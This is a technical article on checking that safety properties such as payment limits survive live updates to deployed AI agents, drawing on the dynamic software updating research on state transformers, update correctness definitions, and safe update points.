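# Verifying Safety Properties Across Live Updates to Deployed AI Systems

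## What can go wrong when a running AI system is changed?

A live update is a change that an operator makes to an AI system while people are using it. Operators of large AI products work this way because there is rarely a quiet time to shut the system down. They replace one version, the incumbent, with another, the candidate, while sessions are open. A session is one continuing conversation or agent task, together with its history.

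Developers usually have some grounds for thinking each version safe: they have tested it, limited its tools, or proved something about one of its components. Those grounds may not hold for a session that begins under one version and ends under another. A form of this problem arises in dynamic software updating, which programmers have worked on for more than thirty years and which replaces a program's code and data without restarting it. *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions* (Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, 2009) describes the basic difficulty: a new version can run correctly from a fresh start and still misbehave when patched into a running program.

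### The five parts of a deployed system

An update can change any of five parts of the system. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. The prompt and settings are the standing instructions and options the model runs with. The tools are the programs it can call. The policy is the explicit rules on what the system may do, such as permissions and spending limits. The last part is the state each session carries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent in much the same way, into model, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow. Policy is a separate part here because the people who control it often don't control the rest.

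The company that trains a model produces its new weights, but several parties can decide which weights generate the next reply. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch models mid-session with a command. Anthropic's *Model configuration* page also describes short names, such as "haiku", that point to a recommended model, which changes over time. If a user's setting is the short name, a session saved on Haiku 4.5 resumes on Haiku 5.5 once the name points to the newer model. To keep the same version, users must give its full name, which is called pinning. An automated safety check can also trigger a switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when the check flags certain requests, the product by default re-runs the request on a less capable model in the same conversation. It shows the user a notice, and the conversation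 stays on that model until the user switches back.

Application developers write most prompts, while administrators at the customer's organisation often write the policy. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings* page, most policy changes reach a running session without a restart. Claude Code fetches settings held on Anthropic's servers at startup and refreshes them every hour. Some changes don't take effect until the developer running the session accepts them, and a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. Two colleagues may therefore be working under different rules at the same time.

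An AI agent's tools often belong to someone else. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside programs. According to the protocol's documentation, a server that changes its list of tools notifies every connected client at once, because the change applies to the whole server. Each client then fetches the new list.

Session state includes the conversation, the results of tool calls, saved memories and unfinished tasks. It changes with every message, even when no update is being released. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* page explains that, in the company's toolkit for building agents, the saved record of a paused run includes the approvals people have already given and the tool calls that still need a decision. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that accumulated context can change a system's behaviour after its weights have passed a safety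 evaluation, even if the weights don't change.

"Version 2" of a running AI system refers to a combination of parts that each change on their own schedule. Evaluating new weights covers only one of those parts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that developers apply the same release checks to changes in prompts, memory and tool rules as to changes in the model.

### Runs, specifications and safety properties

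Checking whether an update is safe requires a definition of "safe" precise enough that an update could fail to meet it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, in which each state after s₀ results from one step of the system. For an agent, a state is the full record at one moment, including the messages so far, the pending requests and the money already sent. A property is the set of runs in which some statement holds. A version of the system has the property if every run it can produce is in that set. A specification lists the properties a system should have.

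A safety property says that some bad event never happens. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and P for the property. Then P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation at all is also outside P.

A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, "The agent never pays an invoice above $500" is a safety property. If the agent pays an $800 invoice, a refund the next day does not undo the violation. "Every invoice eventually gets an answer" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, because at any moment the answer may still come.

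A safety property rules out bad events in a single run, which is narrower than the everyday sense of safety. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives information flow as an example of a requirement that falls outside it. Whether an observer can infer a secret from a system's behaviour depends on how the system would have behaved had the secret been different, so it can't be determined from one run. The same is true of a requirement that a model treat two groups of customers alike. A live update can also break such requirements, but checking them takes other methods, and most of the results on updating running software concern bad events in single runs.

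### Four grades of assurance

People say they have "verified" a system on grounds of very different strength. Four are worth keeping apart.

A proof covers every run, including those nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. The usual way to prove a safety property is an invariance argument. This means finding a statement about the system's state (an invariant) and showing that it is true at the start, that every step keeps it true, and that the bad event cannot occur while it is true.

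A statistical bound puts an upper limit on how often the bad event is likely to happen, but it doesn't show that the event never happens. If 3,000 sessions drawn at random from the traffic the system will face contain no violation, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that still leaves room for nearly a thousand violations daily. The bound also applies only to sessions like those in the sample.

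Outside enforcement leaves the model as it is and adds a separate mechanism to constrain what it does. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it before a forbidden one, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce every safety property, however. This approach is attractive for live updates because its guarantee need not depend on how the new weights behave. The guarantee does require that the mechanism see every relevant step and that its rules not change in the same release.

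Passed tests are the most common evidence that an update is safe, but also the weakest, because they only show what the system did on the inputs someone tried. Hayden and colleagues relied on tests throughout their 2009 study, and called testing "an incomplete measure of correctness".

Verification methods that give more assurance usually work on fewer programs. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) checked a set of updates with two tools. The verifier Thor gave more assurance and could handle many of the small programs written for the study. Otter, which explores a program's paths using symbols in place of particular inputs, gives an incomplete check but could analyse every program in the set, including six releases of Redis, a widely used data store.

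### Two safe versions and an unsafe payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices, with one rule that the agent must never pay an invoice above $500. An approval step marks an invoice as approved, and a pay tool then sends the money.

In version 1, the pay tool refuses any amount above $500, and the approval step checks nothing. In version 2, the developers move the check to the approval step, perhaps so that suppliers hear about a refusal sooner. The new pay tool sends money for any approved invoice without checking the amount. Each version satisfies the company's rule on its own. But if version 1 approves an $800 invoice just before the update, version 2 will pay it, and neither version will have checked the amount.

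| When the switch to version 2 comes | Approval step | Pay tool | Is the $800 paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the payment attempt | Version 1 approves without checking | Version 1 refuses | No |
| Before approval | Version 2 refuses | Not reached | No |
| Between approval and payment | Version 1 approves without checking | Version 2 pays without checking | Yes |

Neither version contains a bug in the ordinary sense, but version 2's pay tool relies on the invariant that every invoice marked approved is for $500 or less. The invariant is true when version 2 starts fresh, since no invoice is marked yet, and every step of version 2 keeps it true. But a session inherited from version 1 can arrive with an $800 invoice already marked, which makes the invariant false when version 2 takes over. A correct proof about version 2 therefore doesn't apply to that session, and neither does a statistical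 bound from fresh version 2 sessions or any number of passed tests. Enforcement also fails in this case, because the update changed where the limit is enforced. A fixed $500 limit at the company's bank, outside both versions, would have stopped the payment.

Chen and colleagues describe a general pattern in which legitimate state becomes unsafe when a change extends its authority beyond the conditions under which it was valid. In version 1 the mark "approved" meant only that the invoice could go to the pay tool for checking, but in version 2 it means that the invoice has cleared the limit. Chen and colleagues focus mainly on agents that rewrite their own memory and skills, but an ordinary software release can have the same effect.

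The reverse update, from version 2 to version 1, would be harmless here because version 1's pay tool rechecks every amount, whatever state it inherits. Rollback, the return to an earlier version after a fault, would therefore prevent further bad payments in this example, though it would not recover the $800. The table also slightly understates the danger. In its first row, version 1 has refused to pay but the invoice is still marked approved, so if anyone retries the payment after the update to version 2, version 2 will send the money.

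The gap between approval and payment is often long enough to be a concern. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building agents on the company's platform, includes an expense agent with almost this design. It validates an expense, waits for a person to approve it, and then processes it. The sample code allows seven days for the approval, and the platform can hold a task for months or longer. A team that releases every week should expect some approvals to still be pending when a new version goes out. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* page warns of incompatibilities "when models, prompts, or tool definitions change" while approvals are pending. It advises storing a version marker with the saved run and resuming the run on the matching code, leaving the application's developer to implement this.

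### The updated run

The payment went wrong in a run that belongs to neither version. It has a prefix under the old version, a conversion of the state, and a suffix under the new version:

s₀ s₁ … sₖ → T(sₖ) → t₁ t₂ …

Version 1 runs until the update point, the moment of the switch, when the state is sₖ. Code called the state transformer, T, then converts the old version's data into the form the new version expects, and version 2 continues from T(sₖ). Hayden and colleagues use this structure in their formal account of updating, where an update consists of a new program and an expression that transforms the running state at the update point before the new code continues. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) calls the combined run a "hybrid execution".

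In the payments example, sₖ contains an $800 invoice marked approved, and T copies the record across unchanged. If T had removed the mark from every invoice above $500, the suffix would have been safe. Developers often update language models without writing a T, so the new model reads the old transcript as it is. This is equivalent to choosing a T that changes nothing, which can be as wrong as any other T.

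An update preserves a safety property if every updated run has the property, for every permitted update point, every state the old version can reach there, and every way the new version can continue. Version 1's guarantee covers the part of a run before the update, and version 2's guarantee covers runs that begin in version 2's own starting states. Neither covers the part after the update unless someone also shows that the transferred state T(sₖ) satisfies the assumptions behind version 2's guarantee.

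Testing the candidate from a fresh start involves no prefix and no conversion, so it does not cover any of the joins between versions. The same is true of a regression suite, a collection of past failures that developers re-run before each release, if every test in it opens a new session.

In a 2009 study, Hayden and colleagues tested what happens when an update takes effect while a program is running, using three years of updates to two server programs, OpenSSH and vsftpd. For each test, they started the old version, applied the update at one possible point, let the test finish, and then repeated this for the other points. For OpenSSH alone, roughly 100 tests and 10 updates gave more than 8 million combinations of test, update and timing. With no restriction on when an update could take effect, 1.48 million of 9.8 million test runs across both programs failed (15%), even though the researchers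 had designed the tests to pass on either version alone. This is not the chance that a real update fails, because one faulty combination of old and new code can be counted at thousands of points, and most failures fell in a few phases of the programs' operation.

Some of the failures had the same form as the $800 payment. In a simplified case from the study, the old version sets up a variable in a late function, and the new version sets it up in an earlier one. If the update arrives after the early function has run but before the late one does, the program crashes, because neither the old early function nor the new late function sets up the variable.

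Testing millions of combinations was feasible only because most were redundant. If nothing the update changes is used between two update points, updating at either gives the same result, so one test covers both. This eliminated 95% of the update points for OpenSSH, but testing the rest still took about 600 hours of processor time. Far fewer tests can be skipped when an update replaces a model's weights, because new weights can alter every response. Updating before a response may lead to a different run than updating after it, so a tester can't assume that one test covers both.

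## What does it mean for a running program to be updated correctly?

The $500 limit was a convenient example because both versions were supposed to obey it. But developers usually release a new version to fix a bug, add a feature or tighten a rule, so the two versions have different specifications. A run that starts under the old version and finishes under the new one needs its own specification, and researchers have proposed several.

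### Two general definitions

The simplest proposal is that an update should change nothing that users can observe. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, wanted a change to leave the system in a consistent state without disturbing the parts it doesn't touch. Hayden and colleagues (2012) interpreted this as requiring the updated program to keep all of the old one's observable behaviour. Bloom and Day had objected in 1993 that this is too restrictive. For example, if a payment agent sometimes pays an invoice twice, an update that stops the second payment would count as incorrect because it changes observable behaviour.

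*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) defines validity in a way that allows bug fixes. An update is valid if, within finite time after it, the program enters a state that the new version could have reached by running from its own start (a "reachable" state).

Hayden and colleagues tested this definition on vsftpd, a file-transfer server whose version 1.1.2 introduced a limit on connections from a single host. Suppose the limit is five and one host has eight connections open when the update arrives. The operator presumably wants to keep them, since preserving active work is the reason for updating live. But a fresh copy of the new version would never hold eight connections from one host, so if all eight stay open indefinitely, the server never enters a reachable state and the update is invalid. An update that cuts off every connection is valid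 at once, but an operator willing to do that could just restart the server.

The definition is too loose in other ways. *Cooperative Update* (Giuffrida and Tanenbaum, 2009) describes a program that counts its tasks. Version 1 adds one to the counter when it sets up a task, and version 2 adds one when it runs the task. If the update arrives between those two steps, the counter goes up twice for a single task. Yet version 2 could also reach a count of two by running two tasks, so unless something else in memory records the true number, the wrong count passes as a reachable state. The $800 payment can pass too, because once the agent has cleared the paid invoice from its memory, it is in a state that version 2 could have reached by itself. Showing that a program ends up in a reachable state is therefore not enough to verify a safety property, which covers everything the program does on the way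 there.

### Why no automatic check can be complete

Gupta and colleagues also proved that validity is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can accept every valid update and reject every invalid one. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

A checker that was right about every update could also decide whether any program Q halts. Suppose the old version of a program keeps a variable called *flag* at 1, while in the new version *flag* starts at 0 and never becomes 1. The new version also has an instruction that, if *flag* is 1, runs Q, then clears Q's data, sets *flag* to 0 and enters the main loop. When the running program is updated and its state is copied across unchanged, *flag* is still 1, so the program starts running Q. While Q runs, the program is in a state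 that no fresh copy of the new version could reach. It gets to a reachable state, the main loop, only if Q finishes, so the update is valid exactly when Q halts.

Verifiers of ordinary, single-version programs have the same limitation and work around it by sometimes giving no answer. Likewise, a checker for updates can accept only correct updates if it is allowed to reject some correct ones. Gupta and colleagues themselves worked out sufficient conditions of this kind for one class of programming languages. Giuffrida and Tanenbaum accept the proof but reject its setting, in which the system switches instantly between arbitrary versions in an arbitrary state. They would let the system wait a few seconds until it reaches a known state. Waiting would not help in the example above, where *flag* is always 1, but developers don't normally write updates like that.

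### Writing down what should hold

The vsftpd case is more serious, because there the definition gives the wrong answer even if it can be computed. Hayden and colleagues conclude that looking for one definition that fits every update was a mistake, and that programmers should instead write down the particular behaviour they expect. Zhang, Ogata and Futatsugi (2013), in *Formalization and Verification of Behavioral Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, similarly call an update correct if the updated system satisfies its desired properties.

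Hayden and colleagues also discuss the vsftpd server. They want connections from one host never to exceed the limit after the update, but they also expect the update to preserve active connections. If a host has eight connections open and the limit is five, the server can't do both. Neither version's code determines which requirement takes priority, so somebody has to decide. One reasonable choice would be to keep the eight connections and refuse new ones from that host until the number falls below five.

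A list of properties can also be too short. Zhang and colleagues examined an update to a locking protocol, which is supposed to let only one process at a time into a critical section of code. The old protocol was faulty because it checked the lock and set it in two separate steps. The update copies the lock's value into the new protocol, while processes already inside finish under the old one. The researchers proved that no two processes are ever in the new critical section together. But using a second tool, which searches for counterexamples, they found that the system can deadlock. If a process holds the old lock when the update happens, the new lock starts out closed. The process later opens the old lock, which no process uses any more, and the new one stays closed forever. The property they proved still holds in this case, because no process can enter the new critical section at all.

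### Client-oriented specifications

Hayden and colleagues write their expectations of a program as client-oriented specifications. Each one is a small imaginary client that sends requests to the program and asserts what must come back. Their running example is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names, called keys, and returns them on request. A specification resembles a test but leaves most of the data open, so one specification covers every key or every amount. Most of their specifications were of three kinds.

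A backward-compatible specification describes behaviour that the update should not change. For example, suppose a client saves a value under some key, and any number of other operations follow without overwriting it. A later lookup must return the saved value, even if the update happens among those operations. An update that loses the value violates this specification.

A post-update specification describes behaviour that only the new version has. Suppose the update adds a delete command. Whatever operations ran under the old version, if a client deletes a key after the update and then looks it up, the lookup must find nothing.

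Conformable specifications are for updates that change the form of a request but keep its purpose. For example, a new version might divide keys into namespaces and require every request to specify one. The state transformer moves existing entries into a default namespace, where the client must be able to find its old values.

Developers can derive many of these specifications from existing single-version ones. They get a post-update specification by adding arbitrary old-version requests before a specification written for the new version. This doesn't work if the original depends on a fresh start, as "the store is empty at first" does. For a conformable specification, the developer supplies a translation from new requests to old ones. If a request has no old equivalent, the specification requires the update to happen before the client makes that request. Developers can also write a specification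 from scratch, for example to define what happens to vsftpd's open connections.

An update can violate even a simple specification that the old and new versions both satisfy. Hayden (2012), in *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates*, gives the example of a thermostat that must return the same number when a client sets a temperature and then reads it back. An update switches the thermostat from Fahrenheit to Celsius and converts the stored value. If the update arrives between the two requests, a client that set 68 reads 20. The conversion is correct, but the client will treat 20 as a Fahrenheit temperature. The developer must change either the update or the specification.

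### Merging two versions into one program

Ordinary verifiers analyse one program at a time, while an updated run involves two and a state transformer. Hayden and colleagues got round this by building a tool that merges all three into a single program:

1. The tool renames every function in the new version, so that both versions fit in one program, and makes the new code call only new functions.
2. It adds a flag that records whether the update has happened.
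3. It routes every call made by old code through a wrapper, which reads the flag and calls the old or the new function accordingly.
4. At each update point in the old code, it inserts a free choice. If the choice is yes, the program sets the flag and runs the state transformer.

A free choice is one that the verifier must consider both ways. The specification then takes the place of the program's main function. For the invoice agent, the merged program would look roughly like this:

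```
updated = false

update_point():
    if not updated and free_choice():
        updated = true
        T()

approve(invoice):
    if updated: approve_v2(invoice)
    else:       approve_v1(invoice)

pay(invoice):
    if updated: pay_v2(invoice)
    else:       pay_v1(invoice)

main():
    invoice.amount = any value
    update_point()
    approve(invoice)
    update_point()
    pay(invoice)
    assert not (invoice.paid and invoice.amount > 500)
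```

If T changes nothing, a verifier finds the bad payment by trying "no" at the first update point and "yes" at the second. If T removes the mark from large invoices, the assertion holds on every path.

Hayden and colleagues proved that the merged program can reach a failed assertion if and only if the old program with its update can. Their proof matches each step of one with steps of the other. It covers single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and they named multi-threaded programs and distributed systems as the next step. Because the specification replaces the main function, the check also leaves out the server's main loop and networking code.

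### What the tools found

The largest program in the study was Redis, at about 12,000 lines of C. Hayden and colleagues wrote six updates that take it one release at a time from 1.3.6 to 1.3.12, and four of them needed state transformers. The updates needed all three kinds of specification. A backward-compatible specification required that saving a value and reading it back work throughout. Release 1.3.8 added a command for increasing a stored number, which needed a post-update specification that became backward-compatible for later releases. Release 1.3.12 renamed a command, which needed a conformable specification. Release 1.3.8 also began deleting sets once they became empty, and the researchers wrote a specification outside the three kinds for this change.

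Otter, the tool that explores a program's paths, checked each Redis specification in between four seconds and five minutes. To test whether it would detect mistakes, the researchers left out state transformation code or put a simple error into it, and Otter caught the mistake every time. In a small program whose update removes duplicates from a collection, the verifier Thor found that the removal code could crash, a bug the researchers had introduced by accident. These results show that the method catches careless mistakes in state transformers, but not how many mistakes it would find in updates written by other people. On Redis, the researchers also had to reduce "arbitrary operations" to a single operation from a relevant subset, so Otter could miss a bug that takes two such operations to appear.

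Merged programs took about four times as long to check as single versions, and at worst 6.4 times as long with Otter and 8.3 times with Thor. The extra time went into modelling update points and state transformers. In Otter's runs, a specification reached 3.7 update points on average, and each point could trigger another full exploration of the program's paths. A fourfold slowdown is modest for a check that covers every allowed moment of update. A more serious limit was that Thor could prove that removing duplicates loses no member of the collection, but not that only one copy of each remains.

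### When nobody has written a specification

Client-oriented specifications need an author, and many programs have never had one. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* deals with this by treating the old program as its own specification, which users infer from its inputs and outputs. Let I be the set of inputs the old version accepts, and I′ the set the new version accepts. Bug fixes aside, the update is backward compatible if

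I ⊆ I′, and for every sequence of inputs drawn from I, the new version produces the same outputs as the old one.

This amounts to the no-visible-change rule, restricted to old inputs. People who use the program as before notice no difference, while new features respond to inputs outside I. Bug fixes don't fit this rule easily, because if the old program defines correct behavior, nothing it does counts as a bug. The paper makes an exception that lets a fix change the output for a given input. But if the program has already produced an output that the fix forbids, nothing the new version does can make the whole run correct.

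An output that was correct when a program produced it can still cause a failure after an update. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes a service that issues access tokens and later verifies them. Its new version uses stronger encryption and can't verify old tokens. If the update arrives after a client has received a token but before a server has verified it, the system deadlocks. Each version of the service has only one internal state, so its memory is the same whether or not a client holds an unverified token, and no state transformer can help. The paper therefore defines correctness for the program together with its environment. After the update, the two together must meet the new requirements and never deadlock. An AI assistant that has emailed a price to a supplier is in a similar position, since the supplier may reply to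 a version that would not have made the offer.

### Three specifications for an AI assistant

Suppose the invoice agent has become an assistant that staff can talk to. One specification of each kind might read as follows.

| Kind | What happens | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-compatible | A user tells the assistant never to pay a certain supplier. Other messages follow, none of which lifts the ban, and the update happens somewhere among them. The supplier then sends an invoice. | The assistant does not pay it. |
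| Post-update | The new version adds a tool that cancels scheduled payments. After any history under the old version, the update takes effect and the assistant cancels a payment with the tool. | The payment never goes out, even if the old version scheduled it. |
| Conformable | The old pay tool takes an amount and assumes US dollars. The new one takes an amount and a currency. Before the update, a person approved a payment of 400. | The payment goes out as 400 US dollars or not at all. |

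Hayden points out that developers can use such specifications as plain-language requirements, or run them as tests by filling in the values they leave open with random or fixed ones. Both uses would work for an assistant today. Merging the old and new versions is also easy, since a wrapper that sends each turn to the old or the new weights takes only a few lines. Proof is much harder, because a neural network has no written specification of its behaviour and no semantics that a verifier can handle.

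The table shows part of the specification problem. Its assertions are precise because they concern payments, which have amounts and recipients. But the first row excludes messages that lift the ban. In the key-value store, operations that overwrite a key can be excluded by comparing two numbers, but no such comparison can tell whether "use your judgement on the overdue ones" lifts a ban on a supplier. Using the old model as the specification doesn't help either. A chat model accepts any text, so I and I′ are the same set, and backward compatibility would require the new model to answer everything exactly as the old one did. *Software Change Contracts*, by Yi, Qi and colleagues, offers a lighter option for ordinary programs, in which developers specify the intended change without describing the features that stay the same. But when weights are retrained, much of the behaviour that needs checking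 is behaviour nobody meant to change.

A verifier also needs rules for what each step of a program does that it can apply to many inputs at once. When Otter reaches the test "amount > 500", it can divide all possible amounts into two groups and follow each group. A language model's weights contain no such explicit test. The model's choice of tool call results from billions of multiplications over the whole transcript, and nobody has a compact description of the transcripts that lead to a given call. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of weights directly, but nothing close to "never pays this supplier".

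A developer can treat the model as one more free choice. The verifier then assumes that the model may request any tool call, with any arguments and in any order, and checks the code around it. If T removes the mark from large invoices, the $500 limit holds under this assumption, and so holds for both the old and new weights. The post-update and conformable specifications can also pass if the tools and stored records enforce them. The ban on the supplier can't pass if it exists only as a sentence in the conversation, because the verifier has to assume that the model may ignore it.

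## At what moments is it safe to switch versions?

A better state transformer would prevent the $800 payment, and so would updating a moment earlier or later. Most systems for updating running programs therefore restrict when an update can take effect. Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that no automatic restriction can be perfect, so the practical way to compare rules is by how many unsafe moments each allows and how many safe ones it forbids.

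### Rules about running code

A function is active while it is running or waiting for a function it called to finish. In many updating systems, an active function finishes in its old version, while any later call goes to the new version. Old code can therefore call new code. If the new version of a function requires two arguments and an old caller supplies one, the program may crash.

Activeness safety forbids an update while any function it changes is active. This prevents the mismatch over arguments, because an update that changes the arguments a function expects must also change the function's callers, and so has to wait until those callers have finished. Ksplice, a commercial tool for patching the Linux kernel, uses this rule.

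The rule can also block an update for as long as the program runs. C programs start in a function called main, which stays active until the program exits. Suppose a new release changes how main reads its command-line options. That code ran once at startup and will never run again, but activeness safety still forbids the update because main is active.

Stoyle and colleagues proposed a looser rule, con-freeness, to allow such updates. It lets an update change active functions, provided that the old code still to run won't call any function or use any data whose type has changed. But old and new code can then mix within one operation. Hayden and colleagues found an example in vsftpd, whose developers had moved the line that reports a successful upload from an inner function to the outer function that calls it. If the update arrives after the outer function has started but before it calls the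 inner one, the old outer function calls the new inner function, and neither contains the line. The client waits for the message until the upload times out. Con-freeness allows this update because no types have changed, but activeness safety forbids it because the outer function has changed and is active.

### A crash that activeness safety allows

The crash described earlier, in which neither version sets up a variable, can get past activeness safety as well. Hayden and colleagues give an example along these lines:

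```
Old version                    New version

foo():                         foo():
    init()                         init()
    bar()                          bar()

init():                        init():
    do nothing                     g = new memory

bar():                         bar():
    g = new memory                 use g
    use g
```

Suppose the update arrives after `init()` has finished and before `bar()` starts. The only active function is `foo()`, which is the same in both versions, so activeness safety allows the update. Con-freeness also allows it because no types have changed. But the new `bar()` then uses the uninitialized `g`, and the program crashes.

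The payments agent has the same structure:

```
handle(invoice):
    approve(invoice)
    # the update arrives here
    pay(invoice)
```

The update changes `approve` and `pay` but leaves `handle` alone, so no changed function is active between the two calls. Both rules allow the switch, and the agent pays the $800. If the agent saves its state and shuts down while it waits to make the payment, no function is active, and activeness safety would allow the update at any time during the wait. The rules check which code is active, but the danger comes from a record left by a function that has already finished.

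That record may be on a different machine. One OpenSSH update added two counts to a packet that the server sends to the client and later gets back. If the update happens while the client is holding an old packet, the new server can't read that packet. Both rules also allow this update.

### Waiting for a quiet moment

Kramer and Magee treat a system as a set of components that carry out transactions with one another. Under their rule, an operator can safely replace a component only when it is quiescent. A quiescent component is not taking part in a transaction and will not start one, and no other component has started or will start a transaction that needs it.

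Whether quiescence prevents the $800 payment depends on what somebody decides to count as one transaction. If handling an invoice from approval to payment is one transaction, the pay tool is not quiescent while an approved invoice is waiting, so the payment can't happen. If approval and payment are separate transactions, quiescence allows the switch between them.

Programmers often approximate quiescence by hand. A server typically runs a loop that waits for a request, handles it and returns to the top. The programmer marks the top of the loop as the only place where an update can happen, because one request is finished there and the next hasn't begun. This took three marks in OpenSSH and two in vsftpd, one in the loop that accepts connections and one in the loop that handles each client's commands.

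### How the rules performed in tests

To compare the rules, Hayden and colleagues worked out which test runs in their 2009 study of OpenSSH and vsftpd each rule would have allowed. In the table below, a good point is one where the test passed.

| Rule | Runs allowed | Failures among them | Failure rate | Good points forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,806,945 | 1,483,801 | 15.1% | 0% |
| Con-freeness | 3,192,113 | 47,887 | 1.5% | 62% |
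| Activeness safety | 2,028,687 | 495 | 0.024% | 76% |
| Points marked by hand | 8,241 | 0 | 0% | 99.9% |

These percentages come from the study's counts for each update. The study's introduction reports that con-freeness permitted 76% of the good points and activeness safety 62%, but the counts give 38% and 24%. A later breakdown also seems to swap the rows for points that both rules allow and points that neither allows.

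Both automatic rules prevent most failures, and activeness safety prevents nearly all of them. Hand-marked points had no failures in 8,241 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because we would expect only about two failures if they failed as often as the points that activeness safety allows. The locations of the failures are more informative. All 495 failures under activeness safety occurred in a short phase after OpenSSH had accepted a connection but before it began to process commands. None occurred inside the main loops, which are the only place where the programmers put their marks.

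Activeness safety also needed an extra assumption to perform this well. Every update in the study changed main, so the rule as stated would have forbidden them all. The researchers therefore assumed that developers had split the startup code into separate functions that finish before the main loop begins. This made the updates possible, but in one OpenSSH update it also moved a change out of an active function, so activeness safety allowed the update, which crashed the server.

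A later version of the study, *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing* (Hayden, Smith and colleagues, 2012), added a chat server called ngIRCd and more tests of vsftpd. With no rule, 1.87 million of 14.2 million runs failed. Con-freeness left 49,075 failures and activeness safety left the same 495, while none of the 11,360 runs at hand-marked points failed. Marking points by hand also took the least work, because the other rules also required developers to find and restructure the main loops. It rarely delayed updates much, since most passes through a loop took less than a millisecond. However, the tests exercised only about 45% of OpenSSH's lines and 53% to 61% of the lines in the other two programs. They also left out behaviour that only one version has, which is often the reason for the update.

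### Safety against promptness

The servers in that study were single-threaded. A multi-threaded program does several things at once, and an update has to work for all of its threads. If each of m threads has n marked points, the program can be in any of nᵐ combinations when the update happens. With two points in each of 16 threads, the programmer has to consider 65,536 combinations. Marking fewer points reduces that number but lengthens the wait for an update.

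The simplest method is to stop each thread at its next marked point until the others reach theirs. But if one thread is waiting for a client that never sends anything, the update never happens and the stopped threads serve nobody. If a stopped thread holds a lock that another thread needs, the program deadlocks. Neamtiu and Hicks, in *Safe and Timely Dynamic Updates for Multi-threaded Programs*, tried 13 updates on three busy servers. With the simplest method, none of the four updates to Icecast, an internet radio server, could take effect within 15 minutes.

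Their solution was to find more moments that are equivalent to the marked ones. Let C be the set of functions, variables and types that the update changes. Let α be everything a thread may have used since its last marked point, and ω everything it may use before the next one. Updating now is equivalent to updating at a marked point if

C ∩ α = ∅ or C ∩ ω = ∅.

If C ∩ α is empty, the thread has used nothing that the update changes since the last marked point, so applying the update now has the same effect as applying it at that point. If C ∩ ω is empty, the thread will use nothing that the update changes before the next marked point, so applying the update now has the same effect as waiting until then. Each thread reports when it enters a stretch of code where at least one of these conditions holds throughout, and keeps running. Once every thread has reported, the system applies the update.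 This method found a safe moment for all 13 updates. It took less than 10 milliseconds for 12 of them and between one and two seconds for the other.

The condition also prevents the $800 payment if the marked points come before approval and after payment. Between approval and payment, α contains `approve` and ω contains `pay`. The update changes both, so the condition doesn't allow it there.

Hayden, Saur and colleagues, in *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, argue that servers don't need such complicated mechanisms. They modified six multi-threaded programs, changing about 22 lines in each, so that a pending update wakes any thread that is waiting for input and sends it back to the top of its loop. In five of the programs, all threads then reached their marked points in under a millisecond. The sixth, Icecast, took about a tenth of a second. Without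 the wake-ups, two of the programs never got all their threads to those points.

These times are not directly comparable with those of Neamtiu and Hicks, although Hayden and colleagues present them as faster. Neamtiu and Hicks started the clock when the operator requested the update, while Hayden and colleagues started it when the first thread reached a marked point. Both methods are fast enough for most servers. The simpler one works because a thread waiting for its next request has nothing half done. As Hayden and colleagues acknowledge, a slow client could still delay the update by holding up a thread in the middle of a request.

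Another option is to let each thread switch at its own quiet moment instead of requiring all threads to switch together, as Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) do in *From Global to Local Quiescence*. An earlier paper on the method, *Wait-Free Code Patching of Multi-Threaded Processes*, describes how the system prepares a patched copy of the program's address space and moves threads into it one by one while the others keep running. In a test on a simple network service, the update did not slow responses. The drawback is that old and new code run side by side until the last thread has moved.

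### Quiet moments in AI systems

Most AI sessions don't depend on one another, so an operator can switch each session separately, much as Rommel and colleagues switch threads. Within a session, the operator can switch versions at four obvious points.

| Switch between | Usual wait | What may be half done |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time | Milliseconds | A sentence, or the arguments of a tool call |
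| Tool calls | Seconds to minutes | A plan, with some of its actions already taken |
| Turns | Until the model finishes its reply | Pending approvals, and promises to the user |
| Tasks | Minutes to weeks | Little, apart from saved memories |

The OpenSSH failure rates don't apply to these points, but much of the reasoning does. The gap between turns resembles the top of a server's loop. Switching versions there suits a chatbot that answers unrelated questions, but not a payments agent that approves an invoice in one turn and pays it in another.

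Neamtiu and Hicks's condition is much harder to meet when the update replaces a model's weights. An agent uses its model at nearly every step, so C overlaps with both α and ω from soon after the task begins until just before it ends. This leaves few safe moments to switch except between tasks. Updating a tool is easier. If the task hasn't called the tool yet, and the description the model has already read stays the same, C ∩ α is empty and the operator can switch immediately.

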